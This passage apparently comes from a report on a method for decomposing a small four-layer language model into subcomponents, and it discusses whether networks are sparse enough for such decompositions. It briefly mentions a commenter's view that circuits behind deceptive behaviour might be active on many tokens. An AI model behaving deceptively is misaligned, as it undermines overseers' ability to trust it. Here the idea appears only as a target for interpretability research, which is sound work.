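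Short descriptions may not exist for everything a network does. The two prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" use 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition of the four-layer model. Bushnaq and colleagues note that one must first accept that large networks contain separate mechanisms. A reader commenting on the announcement doubts that transformers are sparse enough, and suggests that the most important circuits, such as those behind deceptive behaviour, might be active on a large share of tokens. The method can find such parts, including the pair that directs attention to recent tokens, which the model needs at more than 96% of positions. But if most of a network's parts were used this often, no decomposition could explain an output with only a few of them.
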